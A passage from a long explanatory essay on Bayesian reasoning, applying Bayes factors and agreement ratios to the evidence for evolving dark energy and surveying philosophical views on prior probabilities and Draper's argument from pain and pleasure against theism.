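| DESI and microwave background | −0.57 | 1.8 to 1 for constant | 3.1σ |
| Both, with DES-SN5YR | +3.32 | 28 to 1 for evolving | 4.2σ |
| Both, with DES-Dovekie | −0.30 | 1.3 to 1 for constant | – |
| Both, with Union3 | +1.37 | 3.9 to 1 for evolving | 3.8σ |
| Both, with Pantheon+ | −1.70 | 5.5 to 1 for constant | 2.8σ |

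The gap between the last two columns is an example of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. The best version of the evolving hypothesis makes the DESI and microwave background data about 500 times as probable as ΛCDM does. But most versions fit badly, and the average probability of the data over all of them is slightly lower than under ΛCDM. The gap does not come from careless statistics by the DESI team. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026) simulated a million sets of DESI data under ΛCDM in a longer paper, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, and found that the team's standard formula had slightly understated the significance of the galaxy result.

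The average depends on the range of values that the evolving hypothesis allows. Ong and colleagues used the DESI team's own ranges, from −3 to 1 for w0 and from −3 to 2 for wa. If a theory justified halving both ranges, and the values that fit the data still lay inside them, each Bayes factor would shift fourfold towards evolving dark energy. The factor of 1.8 to 1 for constant density would become 2.3 to 1 against it. Calling the galaxies and microwave background nearly neutral is therefore safer than saying that they favour ΛCDM. The factor of 28 to 1 with DES-SN5YR is harder to overturn, since both ranges would have to be more than five times as wide to cancel it.

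### The agreement ratio

The 28 to 1 figure is puzzling for another reason. DES-SN5YR alone favours constant dark energy by 1.8 to 1, and DESI alone favours it by 4.3 to 1, but together they favour evolving dark energy by 4.8 to 1, even without the microwave background.

To see how this can happen, let Z be the marginal likelihood of some data, which is their probability averaged over all the versions of a hypothesis. Ong and colleagues measure how well two data sets, A and B, agree under that hypothesis by

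R = Z_AB / (Z_A × Z_B)

R also stands for the remaining evidence, so *agreement ratio* is a safer name. By the product rule, Z_AB is Z_A times the probability of B given A. The agreement ratio is therefore the probability of B given A divided by the probability of B alone, as Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*. A makes B more probable if the ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1, in which case the two conflict under that hypothesis.

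The agreement ratio can be far from 1 even if the two data sets have no errors in common. DESI's errors are independent of the errors in the supernova data, but DESI's measurements narrow the plausible values of the hypothesis's parameters, and this changes the supernova data we should expect. The readings of the two thermometers in a room of unknown temperature were dependent in the same way.

Multiplying out the definition gives Z_AB = R × Z_A × Z_B under each hypothesis. Dividing the equation for evolving dark energy by the equation for constant dark energy gives

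B_AB = B_A × B_B × R(evolving) / R(constant)

The joint Bayes factor is thus the product of the separate Bayes factors, times the ratio of the two agreement ratios. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The table applies the formula to DESI and the DES supernovae. Ong and colleagues report all the figures except the 3.2, which follows from the formula.

| Logarithm of | With DES-SN5YR | With DES-Dovekie |
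|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor, DESI alone | −1.47 | −1.47 |
| Bayes factor, supernovae alone | −0.60 | −1.08 |
| Agreement ratio, evolving | +3.5 | +3.2 |
| Agreement ratio, constant | −0.17 | +2.28 |
| Joint Bayes factor | +1.56 | −1.63 |

In the DES-SN5YR column, the two separate Bayes factors would give odds of almost 8 to 1 for constant dark energy. The agreement ratios are worth a factor of almost 40 in the other direction. (The column adds up to 1.60 instead of 1.56 because of rounding.)

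Under ΛCDM, the DESI and DES-SN5YR results conflict over how much of the energy in the universe is matter. If dark energy is constant, this share is almost the only thing supernovae can measure. The DESI estimate is 0.297 ± 0.009, and the DES-SN5YR estimate is 0.352 ± 0.017. Each is believable alone, but they are nearly three standard errors apart, so someone who accepts ΛCDM and knows the DESI result should find the supernova result surprising. The hypothesis that dark energy evolves has two more parameters, which can account for the difference.

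The recalibration lowered the supernova value to 0.330, less than two standard errors from DESI's. This raised the agreement ratio under ΛCDM almost twelvefold but hardly changed it under evolving dark energy. The joint odds had been 4.8 to 1 in favor of evolving dark energy, and they became 5.1 to 1 in favor of constant dark energy.

The same reversal appears in the three-factor formula when the supernovae are the discriminating data and everything else is the remaining evidence. Given DESI and the microwave background, DES-SN5YR favoured evolving dark energy by 49 to 1 before the recalibration and by only 1.3 to 1 after it. Both ratios depend on the other data too, so they could not have been calculated from the supernovae alone.

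### How a calibration fault can look like support

When two data sets conflict under a hypothesis, the hypothesis may be false or one of the data sets may be faulty. For example, one gauge might measure a lake's depth in spring and another in autumn, each with a standard error of 1 centimetre. Under H1 the depth stayed the same, and under H2 it changed to an unrelated value. Before the measurements, every depth within a range of 100 centimetres was equally probable.

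Neither reading alone favours "change" or "no change". Together, they favour "no change" by 28 to 1 if they are identical, and "change" by 18 to 1 if they differ by 5 centimetres.

Suppose that the lake did not change and the autumn gauge reads 5 centimetres too high. Someone who trusts the gauge will find odds of 18 to 1 in favour of a change. Someone who allows for calibration errors in that gauge, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, will find that the same readings favour "no change" by 3.9 to 1. A calibration error can look like evidence for the more flexible hypothesis, especially if the calculation understates how large such errors may be.

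Popovic and colleagues found problems of this kind in DES-SN5YR. They used new observations of white dwarfs, whose spectra astronomers can model well, to put the brightness measurements of different telescopes on a common scale. They also found that rounding a weight of 1/3 to 0.3 had understated the calibration uncertainty by about 20 per cent, and that an approximate formula for the effect of dust was inaccurate for some kinds of dust. Correcting the dust formula alone moved the data slightly further from ΛCDM, but the recalibration more than reversed this.

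Small errors matter because the case for evolving dark energy depends on comparing near and distant supernovae precisely. The cosmologist George Efstathiou had warned that the comparison has to be accurate to 0.01 magnitude, or about 1 per cent in brightness. He compared supernovae that appear in both Pantheon+ and DES-SN5YR and found that the difference between near and distant ones changed by about 0.04 magnitude from one catalogue to the other. Vincenzi and colleagues replied that most of this came from better modelling in DES-SN5YR and different corrections for supernovae too faint to detect.

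Ong and colleagues conclude that the earlier preference for evolving dark energy came from the calibration, not a physical signal. The agreement ratio cannot establish this by itself, because data sets would also conflict under ΛCDM if dark energy really evolved. The conflict also reached only 2.95σ, barely above the 2.88σ at which Ong and colleagues expected one false alarm among their 248 comparisons.

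The recalibration is better evidence for their conclusion. Popovic and colleagues based it on stars rather than on the cosmological result they wanted to test, and they kept that result hidden from themselves until the analysis had passed a set of checks. Even so, they think it very unlikely that calibration alone explains the disagreement with ΛCDM.

The agreement ratio also depends on the range of values a hypothesis allows. If the lake's depth could have been anywhere within a range of 10,000 centimetres instead of 100, readings 5 centimetres apart would have an agreement ratio of 5.4 under "no change" instead of 0.05, although the gauges would conflict just as badly. Cosmologists therefore also use a measure called *suspiciousness*, which removes this dependence. For DESI and DES-SN5YR under ΛCDM, its logarithm is −3.83, which is moderate conflict on the usual scale. When DES-Dovekie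 replaces DES-SN5YR, it is −1.36, which counts as agreement.

### Other Bayesian analyses and later data

Popovic and colleagues ran their own Bayesian comparison using the recalibrated supernovae, DESI and the microwave background. They found odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of evolving dark energy, and a frequentist significance of 3.2σ. Using the same supernovae and DESI data, Ong and colleagues found odds of 1.3 to 1 in favor of constant dark energy.

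The two teams allowed different ranges of parameters, but the choice of microwave background data may matter more. Ong and colleagues used only Planck, while Popovic and colleagues added measurements from two ground-based telescopes. When Popovic and colleagues tried other background data, the log Bayes factor for evolving dark energy fell by up to 3, which is a factor of 20 in the Bayes factor and more than enough to explain the disagreement. Both teams agree that the recalibration greatly weakened the evidence and that what remains is not strong.

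Hergt, Henrot-Versillé and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification*, also traced the preference for evolving dark energy to DES-SN5YR. They called it "premature" to claim on the basis of DES-SN5YR that ΛCDM needed replacing. They expected the recalibration to turn the preference into a slight one for ΛCDM, but did not repeat their calculation with the recalibrated supernovae. Ong and colleagues' result matches this prediction, but Popovic and colleagues' does not.

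The latest supernova data come from Unite, the merged catalogue of 2,884 supernovae. Camilleri and colleagues found that Unite alone favours constant dark energy by 1.4 to 1. Adding the microwave background raises this to 6 to 1, and adding the galaxies instead raises it to 12 to 1. With all three, however, the odds are 1.6 to 1 for evolving dark energy, and the frequentist significance is 3.3σ. They call the Bayesian result a weak preference, but on their scale odds below 2.7 to 1 are inconclusive.

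Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite: Host-Galaxy Mass Measurements*, report that Pantheon+, DES-Dovekie and an updated Union3 each favour evolving dark energy at about 3σ when combined with galaxy and microwave background data. The three results use nearly the same galaxy and background data, and many of the same supernovae, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent results would be. It is still useful, because it shows that the result does not depend on one team's method of analysing supernovae.

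Some cosmologists are more confident than these odds would suggest. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Her claim is broader than the evolving hypothesis. It could be true if space is slightly curved, for example, although Unite with the other data favours flat space by 3.7 to 1 if dark energy is constant. A Bayes factor of 1.6 would make someone very confident of the evolving hypothesis itself only if they had already strongly favoured it.

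Better measurements of nearby supernovae could help settle the matter. Camilleri and colleagues found that leaving out the nearest 687 supernovae, about a quarter of the catalogue, shifted their best-fitting ΛCDM model by about 2σ. Most of these come from various surveys that used different instruments. A newer survey has measured more than 400 nearby supernovae with the same telescope and filters that DES used for the distant ones. An error in that telescope's calibration would affect both groups, so part of it would cancel when astronomers compared them.

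## Setting and testing the prior odds

The odds for and against evolving dark energy all depend on treating the two hypotheses as equally probable at the start. The latest odds are 1.6 to 1 for evolving dark energy, but a cosmologist who had initially thought constant dark energy ten times as probable would get odds of about 6 to 1 against evolving dark energy. Unless the data are overwhelming, a verdict needs defensible prior odds, and philosophers disagree about how to set them.

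### Equal priors

The *principle of indifference* gives two hypotheses the same probability when nobody knows a reason to prefer either one. It works well for dice, whose faces are physically alike. It also leads people with the same information to the same prior. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Titelbaum quotes, thought "the most elementary requirement of consistency" demanded this agreement.

The difficulty is that there is usually more than one way to describe the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre, and H2 that its side is longer. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory could treat every length as equally probable, or every face area, or every volume.

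| Quantity treated as evenly spread | Full range | Range under H1 | Prior odds of H1 | Odds after data favouring H1 by 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side (cm) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Area of a face (cm²) | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| Volume (cm³) | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 7 |

The same data put H1 ahead, level or behind, depending on how the reasoner describes the cubes. Learning that the factory's machine picks lengths at random would settle which description to use, but the prior would then come from knowledge of the machine rather than from indifference. Lists of separate possibilities also give different priors when they are described differently. Borrowing, theft and mislaying the keys get a third each, but if the owner splits borrowing into "my son took them" and "my daughter took them", the four possibilities get a quarter each and the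 probability of borrowing rises to a half.

Keynes and Carnap hoped that logic could set the priors, by giving equal priors to hypotheses of the same logical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logicians think this project failed. One reason is a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. "All emeralds are green" competes with "emeralds that someone examines before 2030 are green and the rest are blue", and with a similar rival for every other date. With suitable vocabulary, all of these hypotheses have the same form. Since at most one of them can be true, their priors cannot add up to more than 1. Equal priors would therefore have to be extremely close to zero or exactly zero, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

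Treating possibilities as equally probable can lead to contradictions when there are infinitely many of them, even if they are described in ordinary vocabulary. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Norton imagines an infinite space divided into identical cubes, in one of which a single hydrogen atom will appear. Suppose we number the cubes in any order and deal them in turn into four groups. Indifference gives each group a probability of 1/4. But every group is infinite, so we can renumber the cubes in a way that swaps the first group with the other three combined. If the numbering is irrelevant, the first group must be as probable as the other three together, so its probability is 1/2. Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. A Bayesian can accept this and report a range of priors instead of a single one, though a wide range may not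 settle which hypothesis is more probable.

### Track records and plausibility

Doctors base the prior for a disease on how often it occurs. Salmon extended this idea to scientific theories, treating the prior of a hypothesis as an estimate of how often hypotheses of its kind have succeeded. He thought scientists already make such estimates when they call an idea plausible or far-fetched before testing it. For example, physicists before Newton had a reason to expect gravity to weaken with the square of distance, because a force that spreads out evenly from a body covers a sphere whose surface grows with the square of the radius.

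Salmon judged a hypothesis's prior by whether it fits accepted laws, what it claims and who proposed it. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* explained the parting of the Red Sea in a way that violates the conservation of angular momentum, so its explanation deserved a negligible prior. Louis de Broglie's proposal that particles of matter behave like waves gained plausibility from symmetry, since light was already known to behave as both. Proposals from cranks have almost never succeeded. Abner Shimony added that ideas from serious scientists sometimes succeed but usually fail, so they should get priors that are low but not close to zero, leaving plenty of probability for the catch-all hypothesis.

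Norton objects that nobody can say which kind a hypothesis belongs to. General relativity was a theory of gravity, a theory by a physicist with earlier successes, and a theory that required unfamiliar mathematics. These classes may have very different success rates, and there is no rule for choosing among them. The objection matters less for comparing two rivals than for setting a prior for one theory, because rivals in the same field often belong to many of the same classes. The success rates of the shared classes then largely cancel, and only the features that distinguish the rivals have to be weighed.

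Scientists' judgements of plausibility can also be prejudices. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, but it was 1820 before Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that an electric current moves a compass needle. Salmon attributes part of the delay to metaphysical convictions that apparently discouraged others from trying the experiment. A low prior is especially harmful when it discourages people from collecting the data that could raise it.

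### Simplicity, scope and intrinsic probability

The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that the prior probability of a hypothesis depends on its simplicity, its scope and its fit with background knowledge. A simple hypothesis involves few things, few kinds of things and simple mathematical relations between them. A hypothesis with wider scope claims more, which lowers its prior because there are more ways for it to be wrong. Fit with background knowledge matters for most hypotheses. Geologists resisted continental drift, for example, because they doubted that anything could move a continent. But a hypothesis meant to explain almost everything leaves little background knowledge to fit, so its prior depends on simplicity and scope alone. Swinburne gives simplicity more weight than scope.

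His main argument for simplicity is that scientists could not predict anything without it. Suppose that a quantity y has been 2, 4 and 6 when x was 1, 2 and 3. The formula y = 2x fits perfectly, and so does

y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

When x is 4, the first formula gives 8 and the longer one gives 14. People expect 8. Both formulas make the existing data certain, so the preference for 8 has to come from the priors.

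Salmon agreed that simplicity matters but thought that scientists learn from experience how much of it to expect in each field. He cited the psychologist Michael Motley, who criticised Freud's theory of slips of the tongue for being *too* simple. Motley's six-year-old daughter had asked for help cutting up her "meef", and he thought she had more likely merged "meat" and "beef" than revealed a repressed anxiety. If Salmon is right, judging a hypothesis by its simplicity is one way of judging it by track record. Swinburne replies that expecting a past pattern of success to continue already means preferring the simplest extrapolation. His reply is a good reason to think that some preference for simplicity comes before experience, but it does not establish how strong that preference should be.

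Paul Draper bases *intrinsic probability*, the probability a hypothesis has because of its content alone, on modesty and coherence. A modest hypothesis claims little, and a coherent one has parts that support each other. On this view, simplicity matters only so far as it makes a hypothesis more modest or more coherent. Both count because of the product rule. Adding claim B to claim A never raises the probability, and the more probable A makes B, the less the probability falls. Suppose that "Colombian emeralds are green" has a probability of 0.2. If it is true, Zambian emeralds are green with a probability of 0.9 and blue with a probability of 0.02. Then "green in both countries" has a probability of 0.18, and "green in Colombia, blue in Zambia" has a probability of 0.004. The two hypotheses are equally modest, but the first is 45 times as probable because it is more coherent.

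The numbers in this example are priors, and Draper's criteria do not supply them. Modesty is also hard to measure unless one hypothesis follows from the other, in which case they are not rivals. The criteria are more useful for identifying a hypothesis with too many unrelated parts than for assigning a numerical prior. Swinburne's and Draper's criteria can lead to opposite conclusions about theism.

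### Personal priors

Subjective Bayesians let people start from their own opinions, provided these are *coherent*, which here means only that they obey the rules of probability. The usual argument for coherence is about betting. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 both to H and to its negation should be willing to pay 60 pence for each of two tickets, one worth £1 if H is true and the other worth £1 if H is false. Together the tickets cost £1.20 and are certain to pay only £1.

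A person's opinions can be coherent, in that they obey the rules of probability, and still be very strange. Patrick Suppes imagined a man who has bought grapes from the same shop fifteen times and never had rotten ones. He has no other information, yet he gives a probability of 2/3 to the next grapes being rotten. The rules also allow a scientist to give a hypothesis a low prior because she has a hangover, to use Salmon's example.

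Titelbaum answers that subjective Bayesians can add further requirements, such as matching known frequencies and chances, without claiming that only one prior is rational. They can also forbid people to change a prior because they dislike its results, since anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem has to keep their original prior. These rules exclude much wishful thinking, but two careful people can still disagree by a factor of 100.

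### When data swamp the priors

More data can make such disagreements unimportant. In an example from James Hawthorne's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. This result favours a 3/4 chance of heads over a fair coin by about 17,800 to 1. Someone who had thought the fair coin 100 times as probable as the biased one should now favour the biased coin by 178 to 1. Someone who had thought it a million times as probable should still favour the fair coin by 56 to 1, but another 100 tosses with the same result would put the biased coin ahead by 316 to 1.

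Hawthorne proves a general version of this result. If one hypothesis is true, then the likelihood ratio of a false rival against it will very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates. The false rival's posterior probability then approaches zero too, and people with different priors come to agree about it, under the following conditions:

- The prior of the true hypothesis is not too close to zero. People may revise their priors along the way, as long as they do not push this one towards zero too quickly.
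- The rivals are *empirically distinct*, which means that they give different probabilities to some possible results, and scientists keep making observations that could produce such results.
- The results are independent given each hypothesis, or scientists can group them into batches that are. (Hawthorne also proves a version without this condition.)
- People agree on the likelihoods, or at least on which hypothesis each result favours and whether it does so strongly.

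The theorem gives a minimum rate of convergence. If a scientist does 19 experiments, and each has at least a 10 per cent chance of a result that the false rival rules out, the probability of refuting the rival is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86.5 per cent. Many earlier theorems guaranteed agreement only after infinitely many observations. Some were weaker still, showing only that each person should be *certain* that opinions will merge, provided that they agree on which events have probability zero. Titelbaum doubts that such confidence should reassure anyone.

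How long agreement takes depends mostly on how much the predictions differ. If a coin has a 3/4 chance of heads, overcoming prior odds of a million to 1 for a fair coin typically takes about 106 tosses. If the chance is 51 per cent, it takes about 69,000. The statistician Leonard Savage noted that however many observations scientists plan, there will be pairs of opinions that the results cannot be expected to reconcile, even though neither opinion is extreme.

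### When rivals predict the same data

If two hypotheses give a coin the same chance of heads, no number of tosses will separate them. Each toss has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds. Similarly, Copernicus's and Tycho's systems predicted the same phases of Venus, so more observations of the phases could not separate them. Astronomers needed a different kind of observation, the parallax of a star.

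Norton thinks Bayesians handle such cases badly. Physicists in the late nineteenth century tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium they believed carried light, and found none. One explanation is that there is no ether. Another is that the Earth happened to be at rest in the ether during every experiment. Both make the results certain, so the results do not change the odds between them. Yet the first explanation seems to deserve credit for fitting the results, while the second fits them by luck.

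The Bayesian remedy is to give the lucky explanation a low prior. Norton objects that this takes "a curious prescience", since the penalty has to cancel exactly the credit that the hypothesis will later receive. Here, however, the penalty follows from the product rule. The prior of the lucky explanation is the prior of an ether times the probability that the Earth would be at rest in it during every experiment. If that probability is 1/10 for each experiment, independently, three experiments reduce the prior by a factor of 1,000. No one has to foresee the penalty, because each new experiment adds another coincidence that the explanation must include.

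Norton's other example is harder to answer. Suppose a creator made the world in 4004 BC with a fossil record that exactly copies what evolution would have produced over a much longer past. Every fossil, including those nobody has dug up yet, is then as probable on this hypothesis as on evolution. With no coincidences to penalise, the odds between the two hypotheses stay where they were before anyone found a fossil. Most people would give the creation hypothesis very low odds because it needs a creator with one very particular and deceptive aim. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns only the prior, and no future discovery could correct it.

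Evidence can still support both members of such a pair, as the DNA match did for Fred and his identical twin. Hawthorne claims only that if one of the pair is true, the probability of "one or the other" will approach 1. To favor one over the other, people need arguments about plausibility, like those physicists and philosophers exchange over interpretations of quantum mechanics.

The hypothesis that the world was created in 4004 BC with fossils already in the ground has the same observable consequences as the standard history, but the two disagree about whether dinosaurs ever lived. Some philosophers have denied that theories with the same observable consequences are rivals, which may be right for two ways of writing the same equations but is hard to believe in this case. People who find no good argument about the priors can decline to choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations,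 but more data will not settle the question.

### Keeping the evidence out of the prior

When prior odds come from plausibility judgements, it is easy to count the same fact in both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. Salmon describes a Canadian study in which rats that consumed large doses of saccharin were more likely to get bladder cancer. He treats the study as raising the prior probability that saccharin in diet drinks causes cancer in people. Suppose a toxicologist would have put the odds of this at 1 to 50 without the rat study, and the study multiplies them by 5. Her odds are now 1 to 10. If she calls these her prior odds and then multiplies by 5 for the rat study, she will count the study twice and get odds of 1 to 2.

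An analyst can avoid counting the same fact twice by listing the facts behind her prior and leaving them out of the evidence, or by keeping them as evidence and leaving them out of the prior. This is harder for an expert whose sense of what is plausible comes from years of reading, since that reading may have included the data she is now assessing.

A cosmologist can also count simplicity twice. The Bayes factor for evolving dark energy already includes a penalty because the hypothesis spreads its predictions over a wide range of values. If she also lowers the prior because the hypothesis "could fit anything", she penalises it again for the same fault. She may still lower the prior for a different reason, such as doubts about what could make dark energy change.

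### The break-even prior

An author who cannot defend a single prior can report the likelihood ratio and the prior odds at which the two hypotheses would end up equally probable. If the data favour H1 by L to 1, these break-even odds are 1 to L, and H1 comes out ahead if its odds on the remaining evidence are higher than that. The table also gives the prior odds H1 needs to reach posterior odds of 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95 per cent if no third hypothesis is possible.

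| Likelihood ratio for H1 | Break-even odds of H1 | The same as a probability, if H1 or H2 must be true | Prior odds needed to reach 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 6.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | about even |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 53 |

In another of Salmon's examples, a factory's new machine makes 5,000 can openers a day, of which 1 per cent are defective, and its old machine makes 1,000, of which 3 per cent are. A can opener is three times as likely to be defective if it came from the old machine. But the prior odds that it came from the old machine are 1 to 5, below the break-even point of 1 to 3, so a defective can opener probably came from the new one. Each day the new machine makes 50 defective can openers and the old machine makes 30.

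The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an HIV test that detects 99 per cent of infections and gives a false positive for 5 per cent of uninfected people, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 19.8. With that ratio, a positive result makes infection more likely than not if the prior probability is above 4.8 per cent. In a group where 10 per cent are infected, a person who tests positive has a 69 per cent probability of being infected. Where one person in 1,000 is infected, the probability is 2 per cent.

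The prisoner who survived the firing squad had evidence that favored, by a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the hypothesis that its members meant to miss. He should believe that they did unless his prior odds were below 1 to 1,000, as they might have been if he had thought the squad members were his devoted enemies.

Break-even odds are most useful when people disagree about the prior odds. Suppose experts' prior odds for H1 range from 1:5 to 5:1. With a ratio of 3, their posterior odds range from 3:5 to 15:1, and they still disagree about which hypothesis is more probable. With a ratio of 20, the range is 4:1 to 100:1, and everyone favours H1. With a ratio of 1,000, even the most sceptical expert favours H1 by 200:1.

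Very large ratios need a further check, because the probability of an unnoticed mistake matters more than the calculated figure. In 1919 two British expeditions measured how far the Sun bends starlight. General relativity predicted 1.75 seconds of arc, and Newton's theory predicted half as much if light has gravitational mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that Arthur Eddington's measurement favoured Einstein by 15 to 1 and Andrew Crommelin's by about 400,000 trillion to 1. Taken literally, Crommelin's result would overcome any prior that a physicist could seriously hold, but the calculation allows for no errors beyond the stated uncertainty of 0.12 seconds. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that a fault in the equipment made every reading from 0 to 3 seconds equally probable. The ratio then falls to about 1,600, and the break-even odds rise to 1 to 1,600.

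### Reporting only the likelihoods

Elliott Sober would often report only the likelihoods. He points out that people calculate probabilities to settle their own doubts or to persuade others who disagree, and a prior that only expresses how sure someone feels does neither. In a passage that Titelbaum quotes, Sober asks for priors based on either frequencies or a theory that is itself well supported by data. Doctors can often meet this standard, but it is much harder to meet for general relativity, because no one has a sample of universes in which to count how often the theory is true.

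Bayesians agree that priors need reasons, but they accept more kinds of reasons. Hawthorne thinks it would be highly unscientific to dismiss a colleague's hypothesis and offer only one's opinion as the reason. He expects scientists to argue in public about mechanisms, coherence and ad hoc assumptions, and he treats the prior odds as a summary of those arguments. He also points out that anyone can invent a hypothesis that makes all the known data certain. Likelihoods can never count against such a hypothesis, so when scientists reject it, as they all do, they are relying on its low prior.

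Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, goes further and argues that every inference from observation depends on the prior probability of its conclusion. If he is right, no one can draw a conclusion from observation without a prior, so leaving it out is not a more objective way to reach one. Sober can accept this because he offers the likelihood ratio as a report on the evidence, not as a guide to belief.

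Sober should also accept break-even odds, because they are the inverse of the likelihood ratio and publishing them commits the author to no prior. The disagreement is about readers who have neither frequencies nor a well-supported theory to supply a prior. Sober would have them stop at the ratio. But a geologist in 1930 deciding whether to spend ten years on continental drift could not stop there, and had to judge as well as possible how probable it was that continents could move.

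## A full comparison: theism and the hypothesis of indifference

People who disagree about God already share most of the relevant facts, and they have neither frequencies nor a well-tested theory to supply a prior. A geologist in 1930, by contrast, could hope that new data would settle whether continents move. In 1989 Paul Draper, a philosopher now at Purdue University, argued that the shared facts about pain and pleasure are strong evidence against God's existence. The Secular Frontier's *Draper on Pain and Pleasure* (2014) calls his article a classic. Philosophers have disputed almost every step of its argument.

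*Draper on God and Evil* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011) retells an episode in the history of optics that Draper compares to his own reasoning. In the early nineteenth century, the wave and particle theories of light seemed about equally probable on most of the evidence. Siméon Poisson, who believed the particle theory, worked out that if light were a wave, there should be a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. He thought this absurd, but an experiment showed the spot, and the wave theory became the more probable one. Draper thinks that pain and pleasure can provide similar evidence for choosing between theism and the hypothesis of indifference.

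### The two hypotheses

*Theism* here means that an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect person created the universe. The *hypothesis of indifference* is that no nonhuman person acting from kindness or malice is responsible for the nature or condition of sentient beings on earth.

Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, traces the hypothesis of indifference to David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. Hume's character Philo suggests that the first causes of the universe might be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither. He thinks the mixture of good and ill in the world counts against the first two, and the uniformity of nature's laws counts against the third, which leaves "neither" as the most probable.

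Theism and indifference cannot both be true, because a perfectly good creator would be responsible for any pain and pleasure there is. But both could be false, for example if the creator were malicious, or kind but too weak to prevent suffering. Indifference also does not rule out every god, since it is compatible with a creator who takes no interest in animals or people. Draper therefore concludes only that theism is probably false. As shown earlier, a hypothesis with a more probable rival must have a probability below one half, even if the rival is improbable too.

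### Three groups of facts

Let H1 be the hypothesis of indifference, H2 theism, and D everything we know about pain and pleasure. Both words are meant broadly, so grief counts as pain and enjoying Mozart counts as pleasure. Draper calls pain or pleasure *biologically useful* if it contributes non-accidentally to an organism's biological goals, such as survival. For example, the pain that makes a child pull her hand off a stove is biologically useful. He calls all other pain and pleasure *biologically gratuitous*.

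He then divides D into three parts:

- D1: moral agents, such as adult humans, feel biologically useful pain and pleasure.
- D2: sentient beings that are not moral agents, such as most animals, feel it too.
- D3: sentient beings also feel biologically gratuitous pain and pleasure.

By the chain rule, the likelihood ratio for D is the ratio for D1, times the ratio for D2 given D1, times the ratio for D3 given D1 and D2.

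Draper argues that D1 is much more probable on indifference than on theism. Most parts of an organism serve its biological goals, so without further information we should expect pain and pleasure to do the same. Indifference gives no reason to change that expectation. But pain is bad in itself, and a good God would permit it only for a moral reason. God could also have designed creatures that survive without pain. For all we know, his moral reasons would conflict with using pain as a survival mechanism, so on theism we should be less confident that pain serves biological goals.

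He claims only a modest difference for D2. Given theism and D1, we might suppose that human pain has some moral purpose in the lives of the people who feel it. Animals that cannot make moral choices cannot benefit in that way, which is some reason to expect God to spare them. Whether an animal can make moral choices is irrelevant on the hypothesis of indifference.

He again claims a large difference for D3. Nearly all known gratuitous pain is either *pathological*, like the pain of terminal cancer, or of a kind that is normally useful but useless in the circumstances, like the pain of someone burning to death. This is what we should expect if pain is basically a biological mechanism with side effects. God would also want sentient beings to be happy, yet many suffer intensely and for long periods. And on theism we might expect a close connection between gratuitous pain or pleasure and moral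 goods such as justice and virtue, but we do not find one.

If we invent ratios of 10 for D1, 2 for D2 and 10 for D3, D favours indifference by 200 to 1. Draper gives no such figures and doesn't need them, as long as the product is large.

### The explicit argument

Draper later set out the argument in premises, which amount to this:

1. We know D to be true.
2. Theism is not much more probable intrinsically than the hypothesis of indifference.
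3. D is much more probable on the hypothesis of indifference than on theism.
4. So, other evidence held equal, theism is probably false.

In the three-factor formula, premise 2 limits the prior odds using only the content of the hypotheses, and premise 3 gives the likelihood ratio for the discriminating data. The words "other evidence held equal" set the ratio for the remaining evidence to 1. Premise 2 and that phrase together replace the equiprobability condition, and neither is enough alone. For example, if the remaining evidence favoured theism by 1,000 to 1, theism could still be more probable than indifference even if all three premises were true.

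The ratio in premise 3 must also be large enough to outweigh any lead that premise 2 allows theism.

To deal with the problem of old evidence, Draper asks how probable D would be for someone who did not know D and had none of the experience or testimony through which we know it. One of Howard-Snyder's referees complained about the "notorious difficulty" of saying what such a person would still know. Such a person would presumably still know that hearts pump blood and that eyes see, since Draper's argument for D1 relies on such facts, but would never have felt hungry.

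### Howard-Snyder on the likelihoods

Howard-Snyder rejects all three of Draper's comparisons. He starts with a point that Draper can accept, which is that the usefulness of other parts of organisms leads us to expect useful pain as much on theism as on indifference. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether theism gives us a special reason to doubt that expectation, and on how strong that reason is.

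Suppose that, given the other organs, useful pain has probability p, and that God's moral reasons would rule it out with probability q. Then D1 has probability p on indifference and p × (1 − q) on theism, and the ratio of the first to the second is 1/(1 − q).

| Probability that God's reasons would rule out useful pain (q) | Ratio for D1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

Draper says that God's reasons might, for all we know, conflict with useful pain. We can't infer from this whether q is 0.1 or 0.9, and only a high value makes D1 *much* more probable on indifference. Howard-Snyder makes a similar complaint with an example. If 51 of your 100 students are women, and one called Pat is coming to see you, you have reason to bet a small sum that Pat is a woman, but not enough reason to tell anyone that Pat is. If each of Draper's three ratios were 51 to 49, their product would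 be only 1.13.

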